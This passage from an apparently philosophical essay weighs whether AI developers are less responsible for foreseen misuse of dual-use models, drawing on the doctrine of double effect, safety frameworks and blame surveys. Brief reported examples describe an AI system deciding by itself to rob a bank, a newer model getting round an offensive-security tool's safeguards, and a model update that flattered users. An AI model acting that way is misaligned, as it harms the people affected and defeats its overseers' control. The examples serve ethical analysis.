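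That leniency would matter to companies, whose motives are often mixed. But under Cavanaugh's answer about the vengeful doctor, the patient still suffers for the doctor's bad character, which is what made Thomson's example persuasive. A hospital would suffer in the same way if it badly needed a security model and the developer had to withhold it because the developer's chief executive hoped to see a rival hacked.

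Another way to avoid looking inward is to base the doctrine on causes instead of intentions. Nye, in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, finds the criticism of the usual version convincing and defends an objective one, which depends on whether a benefit comes at someone's expense, not on what anyone intended. Thomson had already rejected versions that depend only on the order of causes. Suppose a pilot bombs the factory and the hospital together, and the enemy surrenders out of horror at the children's deaths, not for lack of munitions. Thomson cannot believe that this makes the raid impermissible. An objective doctrine also could not distinguish Dogwood's release from Elm's, because the two cases differ only in what the companies intended.

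### Guiding a choice and judging it afterwards

If Thomson is right, we need to explain why the doctrine seemed so plausible for so long. T. M. Scanlon offers an explanation in *Intention and Permissibility*, an exchange with Jonathan Dancy. People use moral principles both to decide what to do and to criticise how somebody decided. On his account, terror bombing is wrong because terrorising civilians, unlike a military objective, cannot justify deadly force in war. When we criticise the bomber, we say that he mistakenly treated terror as a justification. His reasoning was bad because the act had no justification, but it is easy to suppose instead that his reasoning made the act wrong.

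Scanlon applies this to a patient whom a hospital could cure with a drug. If the staff withheld it, he would die and his organs would save five other people. Nearly everyone agrees that the staff must treat him. Under the doctrine, this is because they would otherwise intend his death. Scanlon explains it without referring to their intentions. He argues that they have a duty to treat the patient, and that other people's need for his organs is not an exception to that duty.

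His treatment of bombing gives developers a usable test. He says a raid that destroys a factory and also demoralises the population is permissible only if it would be permissible as a raid on the factory alone. The demoralising effect may be welcome, but it cannot count towards the justification. Similarly, a developer may count working programs and repaired flaws among the benefits of releasing a model, but not the extra money it will make from selling protection to people the model has frightened.

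Scanlon allows that intentions sometimes matter indirectly. Suppose a candidate tells a friend her strategy for winning an election, and the friend secretly plans to run for the same post. The friend is wrong to keep listening, because the candidate would stop talking if she knew. Similarly, suppose software companies showed Elm their unrepaired flaws on the understanding that it wanted only to help fix them. If Elm planned to train its next model to attack, it would be wrong to accept the information, because it would be exploiting the companies' false belief about its intentions.

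In his later book *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon gives intentions a further role, in what he calls the meaning of an act. Two people may do the same permissible thing, but if one does it out of contempt, those affected have reason to see him differently. Karol Wołk replies that the book attacks an absolutist version of the doctrine, in which permissibility depends solely on intention. The reply has some force, since in the milder version permissibility also depends on how much good an act does. But Thomson's pilot would still have to examine his own intentions whenever the good was enough to justify foreseen deaths but not intended ones.

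McMahan has a stronger reply to the common objection that the terror bomber's victims cannot object to his state of mind, since the tactical bomber would have killed them too. He describes an innocent man whose enemy is about to murder him. You could save him only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, so you may let him die. Instead, you shoot him yourself, because you want his organs for transplants and the enemy might damage them. He dies when he would have died anyway, so he is no worse off, but he surely had a right not to be killed by you. If killing can be worse than letting die without leaving the victim worse off, then intending a death might also be worse than foreseeing it. Critics who aren't consequentialists need some reason to accept the first distinction but reject the second.

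This shows that the doctrine could be true, but not why intention should matter. Scanlon complained that nobody had explained that satisfactorily. Nagel and Quinn come closest to doing so.

### One principle or several

Alison McIntyre, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the doctrine of double effect, questions whether the doctrine is a single principle. Philosophers have used it to explain why doctors may relieve pain at the risk of shortening life, why soldiers may throw themselves on grenades and why pilots may bomb factories. She argues that in each case other considerations mostly explain why the act is permissible.

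Research has found that opioids rarely hasten death when doctors use them properly, so the usual painkiller example describes a rare side effect. The treatment is acceptable because the patient is dying, needs relief and consents to it, but the doctrine's four conditions do not mention consent. Philosophers' versions of the tactical bomber story also leave out his duties under the customary law of war to warn civilians where he can and to take all feasible precautions.

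She also finds cases that the doctrine seems to get wrong. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die exposes the patient to a smaller risk of death as a means of removing a greater one. A parent who throws a child from a burning building does the same. Both intend the exposure to danger rather than merely foreseeing it, yet nobody thinks they act wrongly.

Like the surgeon, a company that gives defenders an exploit-writing model accepts some danger now to reduce a larger one. But the surgeon's patient can consent and is the person she hopes to save, while the people whose records the model puts at risk may never have heard of the company. This difference does not depend on what the company intends, which supports McIntyre's view that more specific considerations decide such cases.

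### Two identical releases

Whether Elm did wrong depends partly on why it is delighted. Suppose security firms will pay Elm for a model that can attack their clients' systems with the clients' consent. Elm then intends the dangerous capability and Dogwood does not. But neither intends a theft, because Elm's plan doesn't depend on anyone being robbed. The doctrine restricts intending *harm*, so its supporters have no more reason to condemn Elm's release than Dogwood's. Thomson, Scanlon and the consequentialists also treat the releases alike, for different reasons.

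A supporter of the doctrine might object that a public model that can write exploits simply is a danger to everyone with data to lose, so Elm must intend the danger too. Even if that is right, McIntyre's surgeon example shows that people may sometimes impose a risk deliberately. We would still have to ask whether the benefits justified the risk, and the two models have the same benefits and dangers.

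Establishing premise 1 may therefore help a developer very little. It shows that the developer did not aim at a dangerous *skill*, but the allowance in premise 2 is for people who do not aim at *harm*. A rival that trained for the skill in order to help defenders can claim the same allowance.

When Elm wants the attacks to happen, the theories disagree. Suppose Elm also sells protection against hackers and hopes that a wave of thefts will bring in customers. On Quinn's view, Elm is using strangers to serve its business plan and needs a stronger justification than Dogwood does, so if the benefits barely justify Dogwood's release, Elm's is impermissible. Anscombe would forbid Elm's release outright if Elm hoped for attacks that would kill people, for instance by shutting down hospitals. Thomson would say that both releases are permissible or neither is, however disgraceful Elm's managers are.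 Scanlon would agree, provided the justification didn't count Elm's extra sales. Since hardly anyone suspects real developers of wanting thefts, this disagreement will seldom decide whether a real release was permissible.

The companies' attitudes are more useful for predicting what they will do next. If an update makes the models worse at writing exploits, Dogwood will be pleased and Elm will probably try to restore the skill. If someone invents an easy way to remove the skill, Dogwood will use that method. Elm will be slower than Dogwood to tighten its safeguards and more likely to train its next model on security tasks, as OpenAI did, though Anthropic's restraint with Claude Opus 5 makes this prediction uncertain.

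If releasing the model is likely to end with Elm loosening the safeguards, a consequentialist can count that against the release today, because the release then does more harm than Dogwood's and may be wrong for that reason. For Thomson and Scanlon, a later decision to loosen the safeguards is a separate act, which would be wrong if the facts at the time did not justify it. Supporters of the doctrine can say the same, and the hopeful version of Elm, which checks the crime figures and worries when they fall, resembles the agent Nagel describes.

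Governments and business partners have to decide how to treat both companies. McMahan imagines a commander who rightly wants to destroy a military target next to a children's hospital and has two pilots. One would fly for the right reason but would probably miss. The other is excellent but would be trying to kill the children. McMahan thinks the commander may send the second pilot, even though that pilot would act impermissibly, because commanders are generally responsible for what their subordinates do and not for their motives. By this reasoning, a regulator could approve Elm's model even if Elm was wrong to release it. But the commander is choosing someone for a single raid, and the bombs and target are the same whichever pilot flies. A regulator may have to deal with Elm for years, so it should take more interest in what Elm wants.

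### A skill the developer was counting on

A company can also depend on a dangerous skill without having set out to produce it. The philosopher Frances Kamm, who agrees with Thomson that victims have no right to an agent's good intentions, puts such effects in a separate category. Her "doctrine of triple effect" distinguishes effects that we aim at, effects that we act because of, and effects that we merely foresee. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) explains the second kind with her example of a party. The hosts want to have fun, but they would not give the party if they had to clean up alone. They go ahead *because* they expect their friends to feel indebted and help, but they do not give the party *in order to* make their friends feel indebted.

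Kamm uses the category to answer a case of Thomson's. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and you can turn it onto a side track that loops back towards them. The five will survive only because the trolley will hit a man on the loop and stop. Thomson thinks you may turn it, although you seem to be using the man just as if you had pushed him onto the track. Kamm replies that you turn the trolley because it will hit him, not in order to hit him. McMahan doubts that you may turn it, because he thinks that if you then found you could free the man, you would have to do so even if the five died.

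Another company, Fir, is in the position that Birch reached with its second model. Coding income alone will not cover the training run, so Fir would not have funded it without expecting general improvement to produce a hacking skill that security firms will pay for. On Kamm's account, Fir could say that it trained the model because the model would be able to hack, but not in order to make it able to hack. Fir's main reason was the coding product, and the security income only removed the objection that the run would lose money. If an agent intends whatever it would not have acted without, then Fir did intend the hacking skill, but Kamm rejects that kind of test because it would also imply that the hosts intend their friends' sense of debt.

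Liao's criticism of Kamm's trolley argument also applies to Fir. Kamm has to say that the aim is to stop the trolley hitting the five from the front, and that the danger from behind is a separate problem. Liao finds this artificial, since anyone would just want the five to live. Likewise, if Fir's aim is to make money, income from security firms serves that aim just as income from coding customers does.

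Kamm's category fits better if the skill solves a problem that the training run creates. Suppose Fir's customers will use its coding model to write far more software than they can check. Fir would cancel the run if this would leave them with thousands of hidden flaws, but it goes ahead because the same model will be able to attack their programs and reveal the flaws. The skill then plays the same role for the coding product as the friends' help does for the party.

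Kamm also relies on Bratman's marks of intention, which favour Fir if it would refuse to add exploit tasks even when the skill failed to appear. Liao shows that this is not decisive with the case of a guest who passes his enemy a tray of nuts, knowing that the enemy has a deadly allergy. The guest intends to kill the enemy even if he would not try again were the enemy to decline. Fir's refusal to add tasks is some evidence, but not proof, that it did not aim at the skill.

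Liao also doubts that the category has much moral importance. Someone who invites a rich friend to an expensive restaurant because the friend will insist on paying is taking advantage of him, even if the purpose of the invitation is to enjoy his company. Fir is not taking advantage of the people hackers may rob, since its plan does not depend on them. But it can't claim, as Dogwood can, that it released its model in spite of the skill.

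Kamm's own view limits what Fir can claim. She holds that if you turn the trolley and then pass up a chance to save the man on the loop, you intend him to be hit. By the same reasoning, if Fir could remove the skill for free but declines because it wants to keep its security customers, it intends its model to have the skill from then on.

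## What developers foresee and what they answer for

Even Judith Jarvis Thomson, who denied that intention affects what an agent may do, allowed that it can affect how much the agent is at fault. Premise 2 of the foresight defence is therefore easier to defend as a claim about responsibility than about permissibility. How much the defence excuses a developer depends on the kind of responsibility and on what the developer foresaw.

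### Owing an answer and deserving blame

Suppose Dogwood regrets its model's hacking skill but releases the model anyway, and thieves use it to steal a clinic's patient records. Dogwood is accountable to the patients, who can ask why it released a model that could do this and what it did to prevent such thefts. Dogwood is blameworthy only if its answer is poor, but under some legal rules it might be liable even if its answer is good.

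Dogwood cannot avoid the patients' questions by saying that it never wanted the theft. The doctrine of double effect does not exempt it, as Suzanne Uniacke points out in Rappert and Selgelid's volume. On her account, an agent is responsible for a foreseen harm in the sense that she must take it very seriously when deciding what to do, and must justify having brought it about. She must therefore also look for a way to achieve the good without the harm. The driver who swerves into a pedestrian owes his family an explanation, and sparing the children is a good one.

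John Forge, in the same volume, criticises the opposite view, that people are responsible only for what they intend. The philosopher John Mackie called this the "straight rule" of responsibility, and Forge thinks it became a kind of orthodoxy without a convincing argument. He considers a physicist who studies how to reprocess spent nuclear fuel and says she does it to make better fuel rods and get rid of dangerous waste. The same process can yield material for bombs, but she leaves that out because it is not one of her reasons. Forge points out that she could instead say that she does the work for the fuel rods, that she knows it could help to make weapons, and that this knowledge made no difference to her choice. She would then have admitted to a decision about the weapons, and people could reasonably ask her to defend it.

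Intention matters more to blame than to accountability, because we blame people partly for the attitudes their actions show. If Elm released the same model hoping thefts would bring in customers for its security products, the patients would have reason to resent Elm more than Dogwood, so Premise 2 is right about these two companies.

But suppose a third company, Gorse, releases the same model after its managers read a forecast of the thefts and do not care. Gorse foresees the thefts without intending them, as Dogwood does, yet the patients might resent Gorse almost as much as they resent Elm. Dogwood deserves less blame than Gorse because it took the victims seriously, assuming that its regret affected what it did. A developer that wants leniency therefore has to show some concern for the people at risk, not only that it had no bad aim.

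### How sure the developer was, and of what

Foresight comes in degrees, and a developer may have a different degree of it for each danger.

| Degree of foresight | What the developer believes beforehand | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | The danger will arise | People will try to write phishing messages with a popular chatbot |
| Probable | The danger is likely to arise | A more capable general model will be better at hacking than the last one |
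| Possible | The danger might arise | GPT-5.3-Codex might remove obstacles to large-scale cyber operations |
| Unforeseen but foreseeable | Nothing, though it should have considered the danger | A model that learns from users' approval starts to flatter them |

Developers know from their own records that people use their models for phishing. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reviews the abuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish. It finds that attackers use models mainly to gather information, write and debug malicious software, and produce material for phishing and similar tricks. Any company that releases a comparable model can be sure that some people will try the same things.

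Fuller statements of the doctrine of double effect give more weight to a certain harm than to a probable one, other things being equal. Uniacke observes that someone making a dual-use decision often cannot tell how probable the bad use is, partly because it depends on another person's choice. This uncertainty seems to help the developers' case, but it helps less when a model has a great many users.

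Suppose 100 million people use a model, one in a million of them tries to commit a serious theft with it, and one attempt in fifty succeeds. The company should expect 100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/50 = 2 successful thefts. If the users act independently, the chance of at least one theft is about 1 − e⁻², or 86%. If better safeguards halve the success rate, the expected number of thefts falls to one, but the chance of at least one falls only to 63%. A theft is probable in both cases, even though the better safeguards prevent half of the expected harm. For a product with so many users, the expected amount of harm is a better measure of what the company has to justify than the chance that some harm will occur.

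The company in this example knows roughly how much misuse to expect but not who will commit it. Uniacke describes a similar case in which a woman takes a job as a bartender. However careful she is, she will almost certainly at some point serve someone who then drives drunk and may kill somebody. Because she knows this, she should take general precautions, such as learning to recognise when a customer has had enough. If a customer staggers up to the bar with his car keys in his hand, she also has to refuse to serve that customer.

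Likewise, a developer that knows only that some of its users are thieves can build filters and look for suspicious patterns of use. Once it has seen a particular account planning an attack on a hospital, it has to deal with that account. If it does nothing, it is more to blame for that attack than for a theft by someone it could not have identified. But not knowing which user will steal does not make the theft an accident. A woman who loses her savings has little reason to be satisfied with the explanation that the company expected two victims but did not know she would be one of them.

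### What safety frameworks prove

Several AI developers publish the harms they are worried about in safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them and describe the protections that each threshold will require. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, covered hacking, persuasion, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and models that act on their own, but OpenAI first treated a model as having "High" cyber capability about two years later, with GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for chemical and biological weapons likewise describes a danger that the company judged Claude Opus 5 did not yet pose.

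A developer with a framework therefore cannot credibly argue that nobody could have predicted that a general model would learn to break into software, because its own policy covers that possibility. Forge makes a similar point about scientists, who often have to list possible applications of their research when they apply for funding and so cannot easily claim afterwards that its uses were impossible to foresee.

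Listing a dangerous capability in a framework does not prove that the developer expected it in a particular model, or expected anyone to use it for a particular crime, because a careful company may list a danger it thinks unlikely. A company without a framework can foresee the danger just as well, since it can read its rivals' policies. Once a few leading developers have published similar warnings, other developers have little excuse for overlooking them, and it would be perverse to treat only the companies that wrote the warnings as having foreseen the danger.

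Developers can predict some features of a model before they train it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that it had accurately forecast how well the finished model would predict the next token, based on trial models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It had also forecast the model's success on some programming problems, but said other abilities remained hard to predict.

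It has since proved easier to predict that models will get better at hacking than by how much. Claude Opus 4.6's poor results at exploiting Firefox were little help in predicting how well Claude Mythos Preview would do. Outside developers were also surprised. Happe and colleagues describe a hacking program called cochise, which runs on whatever language model its user connects to it. Its success rate reportedly rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the models that appeared around November 2025. After jumps like these, a developer has good reason to expect its next general model to be better at hacking, but its estimate of the improvement might be off by a factor of ten or more.

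This uncertainty matters less than it might seem, because a developer makes at least two decisions. When it starts a training run, it may have only a rough idea of what the model will be able to do, but it can test the model before deciding whether to release it. Thieves cannot use a model until they have access to it, so what the developer knows at release matters more to its responsibility for their thefts. When Anthropic began training Mythos Preview, it may not have known how good the model would be at writing exploits, but it knew when it chose to give the model only to selected partners. A company that released such a model to everybody could not excuse itself by saying that the skill had surprised it during training.

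In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its framework. It said it would deal with the risk in other ways, including rules against using its products for political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The 2023 document still shows that OpenAI had foreseen the danger, but the company may now learn less about how persuasive its later models are. If a company is surprised by a skill it stopped measuring, it is partly responsible for that surprise.

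A company may reasonably drop a category from its framework, keeping the framework for the worst catastrophes and handling lesser harms elsewhere. But that decision depends on a judgement about how bad a danger is, which the company has to revise as evidence comes in. The 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, in which AI was more persuasive than debate champions, is such evidence. If somebody now used an OpenAI model to deceive voters on a large scale, OpenAI would owe the public an explanation of why it had dropped the category. Whether it was to blame would depend on how well its other measures worked.

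### Failing to look

Later that April, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew for flattering users. The company said it had no specific test for flattery before the launch, and that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. Persuasion tests might not have caught the problem either. But the year before, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had published their findings on the danger of rewarding users' approval, and OpenAI had just added a reward of that kind. The problem was therefore foreseeable, although OpenAI apparently did not foresee how serious it would be.

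In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) argue that developers are responsible for any use of their systems that they could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they did. They imagine a machine that kills a random person if somebody takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. A woman who has never heard of the machine and happens to breathe at that rate causes a death but is not morally responsible for it. By contrast, someone who throws a rock at another person's head cannot escape responsibility by refusing to think about what will happen.

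Trusilo and Danks do not define "reasonably". They think their argument does not need a definition because almost any civilian AI system could obviously be useful to people fighting a conflict. That is true but too general to guide a developer. A company cannot decide what to test or whom to refuse just from knowing that an army might use its model for something.

Trusilo and Danks's proposal for testing is more helpful. A developer would ask experts and non-experts to attempt the same tasks with its model. For example, experienced commanders and college students might each plan a military operation. By comparing the results, the developer would learn how much its model adds to what untrained people can do, instead of having only a vague idea that it might help them. Trusilo and Danks think that precautions like this can reduce or even remove a developer's responsibility. They are probably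 right about blame, but the developer would still be accountable, since it would have to describe its tests to show that it had been careful.

Forge argues that people can be blamed for failing to foresee harm only if they already had a responsibility to look ahead. A lifeguard who fails to notice a toddler struggling in the pool has done wrong because watching the pool is her job, but an ordinary swimmer who fails to notice has not. Forge thinks scientists have such a responsibility because their work affects other people so profoundly. He does not expect Newton to have foreseen every application of the theory of gravitation, but in 1939 and 1940 physicists could see that publishing everything known about the uranium nucleus might encourage the Nazis to build an atomic bomb. Developers of general models are much closer to those physicists than to Newton, since they already know which dangers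 to look for.

A reckless person knows about a risk and takes it anyway, but a negligent person does not know she is taking one, so it may still seem unfair to blame her. Perhaps she is to blame for an earlier choice that left her ignorant, such as skipping a safety course. Or perhaps her failure to notice the danger shows that she cares too little about other people, even if she never chose to ignore them. With companies, the first explanation will usually be enough. Somebody decides how much time and money to spend on testing, and a danger often goes unnoticed because that person allowed too little of either.

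Sometimes, too, nobody is to blame for a failure of foresight. Happe and colleagues imagine a programmer who builds an automated tool that uses a language model to test the security of computer networks. She gives it the best available safeguards against attacking systems outside its assignment. Later, a user connects a newer model, which gets round the safeguards in a way she could not reasonably have anticipated. She has helped to cause the resulting harm and may still have duties as the tool's maker. But Happe and colleagues argue that there is little basis for blaming her, because she could neither foresee the harm nor prevent it.

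They contrast this with a theory by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, which by default assigns full responsibility to everyone whose actions contributed to such an outcome, whatever they intended. Floridi's rule makes sense for accountability, because after a serious attack the public should be able to question everyone who contributed, including the programmer. But using it to assign blame would be unjust to her, because she took every precaution anyone could have thought of.

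Her excuse is getting weaker, however. Anyone who has read about the improvement in cochise knows that a new model can make an old tool much more capable. A programmer who builds such a tool today may not know how a future model will defeat her safeguards, but she should expect that one eventually will, and she could at least stop the tool from accepting models she has not tested.

A developer can also give up its power to prevent harm. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can add a safeguard when it discovers a danger, or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, other people can keep copies that it cannot change. It may then be unable to stop a later attack, but this is a weak excuse if it could foresee such attacks when it published. The company may have had good reasons to publish, and it has to give them.

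Bryn Williams-Jones, a bioethicist at the University of Montreal, similarly argues in *When Intent Isn't Enough* that debates about dual-use research too often focus on what the researchers were trying to do. He gives the example of contact-tracing tools, which public health agencies used to slow the spread of COVID-19 but which also raised fears of long-term surveillance. No one could tell from the designers' intentions what might later happen to the data. Williams-Jones would rather ask who is in a position to notice a risk and what those people are able and willing to do about it.

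He stresses that researchers, funders and governments share the responsibility and that none of them controls the whole process. Each could use this as an excuse, but applying his question to a new general model gives a fairly definite answer. Before release, the developer bears most of the responsibility because it can always delay and is usually the only organisation that can test the model thoroughly, unless it invites others in. After release, outside researchers may notice dangers that the developer missed, and governments can act on them.

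Williams-Jones also warns that people sometimes use "dual use" as an accusation, which discourages researchers from discussing risks at all. The same could happen to developers. If a company deserves more blame because its tests revealed a danger, its managers may prefer not to run the tests. Trusilo and Danks's standard removes most of this temptation, since a company that avoids looking is still responsible for what it would have found. A company that does find a danger has done what it should, and should be blamed only for responding badly.

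### How people judge foreseen harm

Defenders of premise 2 often appeal to common sense, and surveys can test whether ordinary people really are more lenient about side effects. Survey results can also help predict how the public or a jury will react to a developer, but they cannot show that the public is right.

In the best-known experiment, described in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (Knobe, 2003), 78 people in a Manhattan park each read one of two short stories. In the first, a company's vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he does not care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The second story is the same except that the programme helps the environment. Of the people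 who read the first story, 82% said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read the second said that he had helped it intentionally.

A second experiment, with 42 people, replaced the chairman with a lieutenant who cared only about capturing a hill. When his order moved soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of danger, 30% said he had done so intentionally. Across both experiments, on a scale out of 6, people gave the characters who caused harm an average of 4.8 for blame and those who helped an average of 1.4 for praise.

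These people thought someone can deserve heavy blame for a harm he did not aim at. But neither experiment included a character who *wanted* to do the harm, so they cannot show whether people would have blamed him more. The chairman and the lieutenant also say that they do not care, which makes them more like Gorse than Dogwood. Knobe warned that ordinary language does not settle whether a side effect is intentional.

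Feltz and May (2017), in *The means/side-effect distinction in moral cognition*, made the comparison that Knobe left out by combining 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. In studies that gave each case to a different group, judgments of harm as a means and harm as a side effect differed by an average of 0.87 standard deviations. Feltz and May call the overall difference small, although 0.87 is large by the usual convention. They also found that the size of the difference depended mainly on whether the agent caused the harm through personal contact, which typically involves physical force.

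That finding is awkward for developers because it suggests that some of what looks like concern about using people as a means is concern about physical contact. A company that releases a model does not touch its victims, whether or not it intends to harm them. People may therefore see less difference between a developer that intends a harm and one that only foresees it than between the corresponding characters in the usual moral puzzles.

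More recent experiments concern AI developers directly. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave people in the UK and the US one of two stories in which an AI system steals millions from a bank's customers. In the first, which 81 people read, the developer's tests had shown that the system could identify banking infrastructure and suggest ways to attack it. The developer released it anyway to get ahead of its competitors, and a malicious user told it to break into the accounts. In the second, which 78 people read, the developer had not done enough security testing. A user asked the system only to make money quickly, and the system decided to rob the bank. Participants rated everyone involved from 0 to 100.

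| Average rating | Developer found the danger | Developer failed to test |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for the developer | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| How far the developer could foresee the outcome | 80.8 | 61.7 |
| Blame for the user | 87.5 | 36.4 |

Participants thought the developer that had found the danger was much better able to foresee the theft, but the difference in blame was small and not statistically significant. The stories also differ in other ways, such as the first having an obvious villain to share the blame and the second having a user who meant no harm. The result therefore does not show that people regard failing to look as being as bad as knowing and going ahead. To isolate the effect of the developer's knowledge, the experiment would have needed the same user and the same request in both stories.

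The first story also allows a rough comparison between intending a harm and foreseeing it. The user, who wanted the theft, received 87.5 for blame, while the developer, who only foresaw that something like it could happen, received 77.8. This fits premise 2, but a difference of about ten points reduces the developer's blame only a little, and some of it may be because the user gave the order.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of harm that nobody intended, such as an AI system deleting a business's data. The participants divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and, at first, the system itself. They also said whether each person or company was obliged to prevent the harm and able to do so. In 84% of comparisons between two parties that had both contributed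 to the harm, the one with more of these features received at least as much fault as the other. Random allocation would have produced 58%. Ordinary judgements of legal fault thus broadly agree with Happe and colleagues' view that the power to prevent a harm matters.

The experiment also found that people's verdicts depend on who can be blamed. About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that the system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. In 71 of the 97 cases where the system had received some fault, part of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Much of this happened because participants increased everyone's share in proportion, but in 26 cases the victim or the user received more than a proportional increase would have given them.

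One participant assigned 40% of the fault for a leaked manuscript to the company, 35% to the user, 15% to the AI system and 10% to the victim. When the system was excluded, the company's share fell to 30%, while the user's rose to 45% and the victim's to 25%. The story was the same both times, so the company's ability to foresee or prevent the leak had not changed.

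## When someone else does the harm

A thief who uses an AI model to steal a clinic's patient records makes a choice that the model's developer did not make. Premise 3 of the foresight defence relies on that choice to shift responsibility away from the developer. But none of the four conditions of double effect mentions other people's choices, and philosophers disagree about whether the doctrine applies to dual-use technology.

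### Whether dual use is a case of double effect

Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, describe scientists in Australia who tried to make an infectious contraceptive for mice, which periodically breed out of control there. They added one gene to a mild mousepox virus and accidentally produced a strain that killed even vaccinated mice. The same technique might produce a smallpox virus that overcomes human vaccines. The scientists had a good aim, and by the time they published, their work had a foreseeable bad use. But Miller and Selgelid point out that researchers like these face a dilemma only because of what other people might do.

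In *Double Effect and Dual Use*, Adam Briggle finds the doctrine helpful for sorting out the questions. If someone is engineering a deadlier germ in order to hurt people, others should obviously stop him. The cases are harder when nobody intends harm, and we have to ask whether the benefits outweigh the foreseen harm and whether some results would be so appalling that society should ban the research. Briggle prefers ordinary risk assessment to the doctrine for answering those questions.

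Hähnel thinks dual use may be a special case of double effect, though he lists several differences. Debates about dual use more often concern the intentions of groups than of individuals, involve probabilities, and focus mainly on how to avoid helping someone else do wrong. He still thinks the doctrine is worth using, because without it we might overlook what the people with a stake in a technology are trying to do.

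Suzanne Uniacke, in her chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's volume, argues that dual use is not a standard case for the doctrine. In a standard case, the agent is sure or nearly sure that the harm will happen, usually cannot achieve the good without it, and causes it directly. In dual use, the harm is uncertain and depends on someone else's choice. Uniacke still sees no reason in principle why the doctrine could not cover harm that results from another person's choice, and she applies it to three examples.

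In the first, the driver whose brakes have failed swerves away from the children as before, but she will hit the pedestrian only because somebody jostles him into her path. In the second, the Gestapo threatens to torture or kill a hostage unless a woman says where a Jewish family is hiding. She refuses, foreseeing what will happen to the hostage. In the third, a bartender will almost certainly serve a drunk driver one day.

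None of these cases is quite like publishing dangerous research. The driver hits the pedestrian with her own car. The woman who refuses to inform does nothing to the hostage, and her silence gives the Gestapo no means of hurting him. The bartender comes closest, because she does something that helps another person do wrong, and the harm follows only indirectly.

The difference between the second and third examples matters to developers. Suppose a company withholds a model that finds software flaws, and criminals break into a hospital that could have used the model to protect itself. The company may have foreseen the break-in, but it did not help the criminals. If it had released the model and the criminals had used it to break in, it would have given them the means. Developers sometimes argue that withholding a model also leads to deaths, and they may be right. But Uniacke treats responsibility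 for a refusal to act as much more contentious, so on her account a developer is more clearly answerable for the harm it enables than for the harm it fails to prevent.

It matters little whether dual use counts as double effect. A developer that met all four conditions would have shown that its act was permissible, but by justifying the foreseen misuse rather than by attributing it to someone else. Selgelid (2016) draws much the same lesson from Uniacke in *Gain-of-Function Research*, an analysis that the US National Institutes of Health commissioned on experiments that make germs more dangerous. He reads her as showing that scientists are responsible for harms they both foresee and enable.

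### Answering for another person's act

Uniacke turns this into a test. A person is answerable for what someone else does if, at the time of her own act:

1. she can reasonably foresee that another agent will bring about the bad effect; and
2. by acting as she does, she gives someone the means or the opportunity to bring it about.

The two conditions are jointly sufficient, but Uniacke does not claim they are necessary. Someone who meets both is partly culpable for the misuse if she has no justification or excuse. She also has a stronger duty than a bystander to try to prevent it.

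This argument may prove too much. Suppose a publisher sells an organic chemistry textbook to 100,000 students. One of them will quite possibly use it eventually to make a poison, and the book will have been part of his means. Briggle reports an extreme version of this worry from the philosopher Stanley Rosen, who observed that all the fundamental parts of natural science might lead to the destruction of the human race. Rosen added, as a deliberate absurdity, that the only secure protection would be to abolish science and kill all children, since nobody can tell which of them will grow up to discover something lethal.

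Uniacke's test does not go that far, because a person can be answerable for an act that was not forbidden. The publisher can reasonably answer that the book trains chemists and gives a poisoner little that he could not find in a library. But the duty of prevention is harder to accept here, since nobody thinks a publisher should interview its readers. The test therefore needs to account for how much harm the means could do and how much they add to what a wrongdoer could already do.

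Seumas Miller, in the same volume, proposes a "no means to harm" principle, which has a higher threshold. It forbids foreseeably providing others with the means to intentionally do great harm, even if the provider doesn't intend it. The principle assumes that the thing provided is a means to great harm and that the recipients will do such harm if they get the chance. A textbook is hardly such a means, and most of its readers would not do great harm if they could. The principle has exceptions, such as giving guns to the police.

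A gun shop sells a complete means of killing, so its responsibility depends mostly on the customer. The owner can defend selling a rifle to a hunter he had no reason to suspect, even if the hunter later shoots someone, but he can't defend selling one to a man who had just threatened to kill his own wife.

Arms manufacturers have long had a version of the foresight defence. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Douglas (2014) notes that they may say they need not consider how people will use their weapons, because they neither intend the misuse nor are directly responsible for it. These two claims are almost exactly premises 1 and 3. Douglas grants that both may somewhat weaken a manufacturer's obligation to consider misuse, but says most people think the obligation remains, at least in some cases. He expects them to take a similar view of companies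 whose household cleaning products can also be used to make illegal drugs. The defence seems no stronger when AI developers use it.

Developers of general models meet Uniacke's first condition, since they know from their own abuse reports what misuse to expect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, covers attempts at hacking, influence campaigns, fraud and biological misuse.

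On the second condition, a model provides more than a textbook does. It can answer the attacker's own question, correct mistakes and, in hacking, do much of the work. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. People were behind that attack, so premise 3 was true of it. But when attackers supply the target and motive and the model supplies most of the skill and labour, the developer is more closely involved than a gun maker, because a gun still needs someone to aim it.

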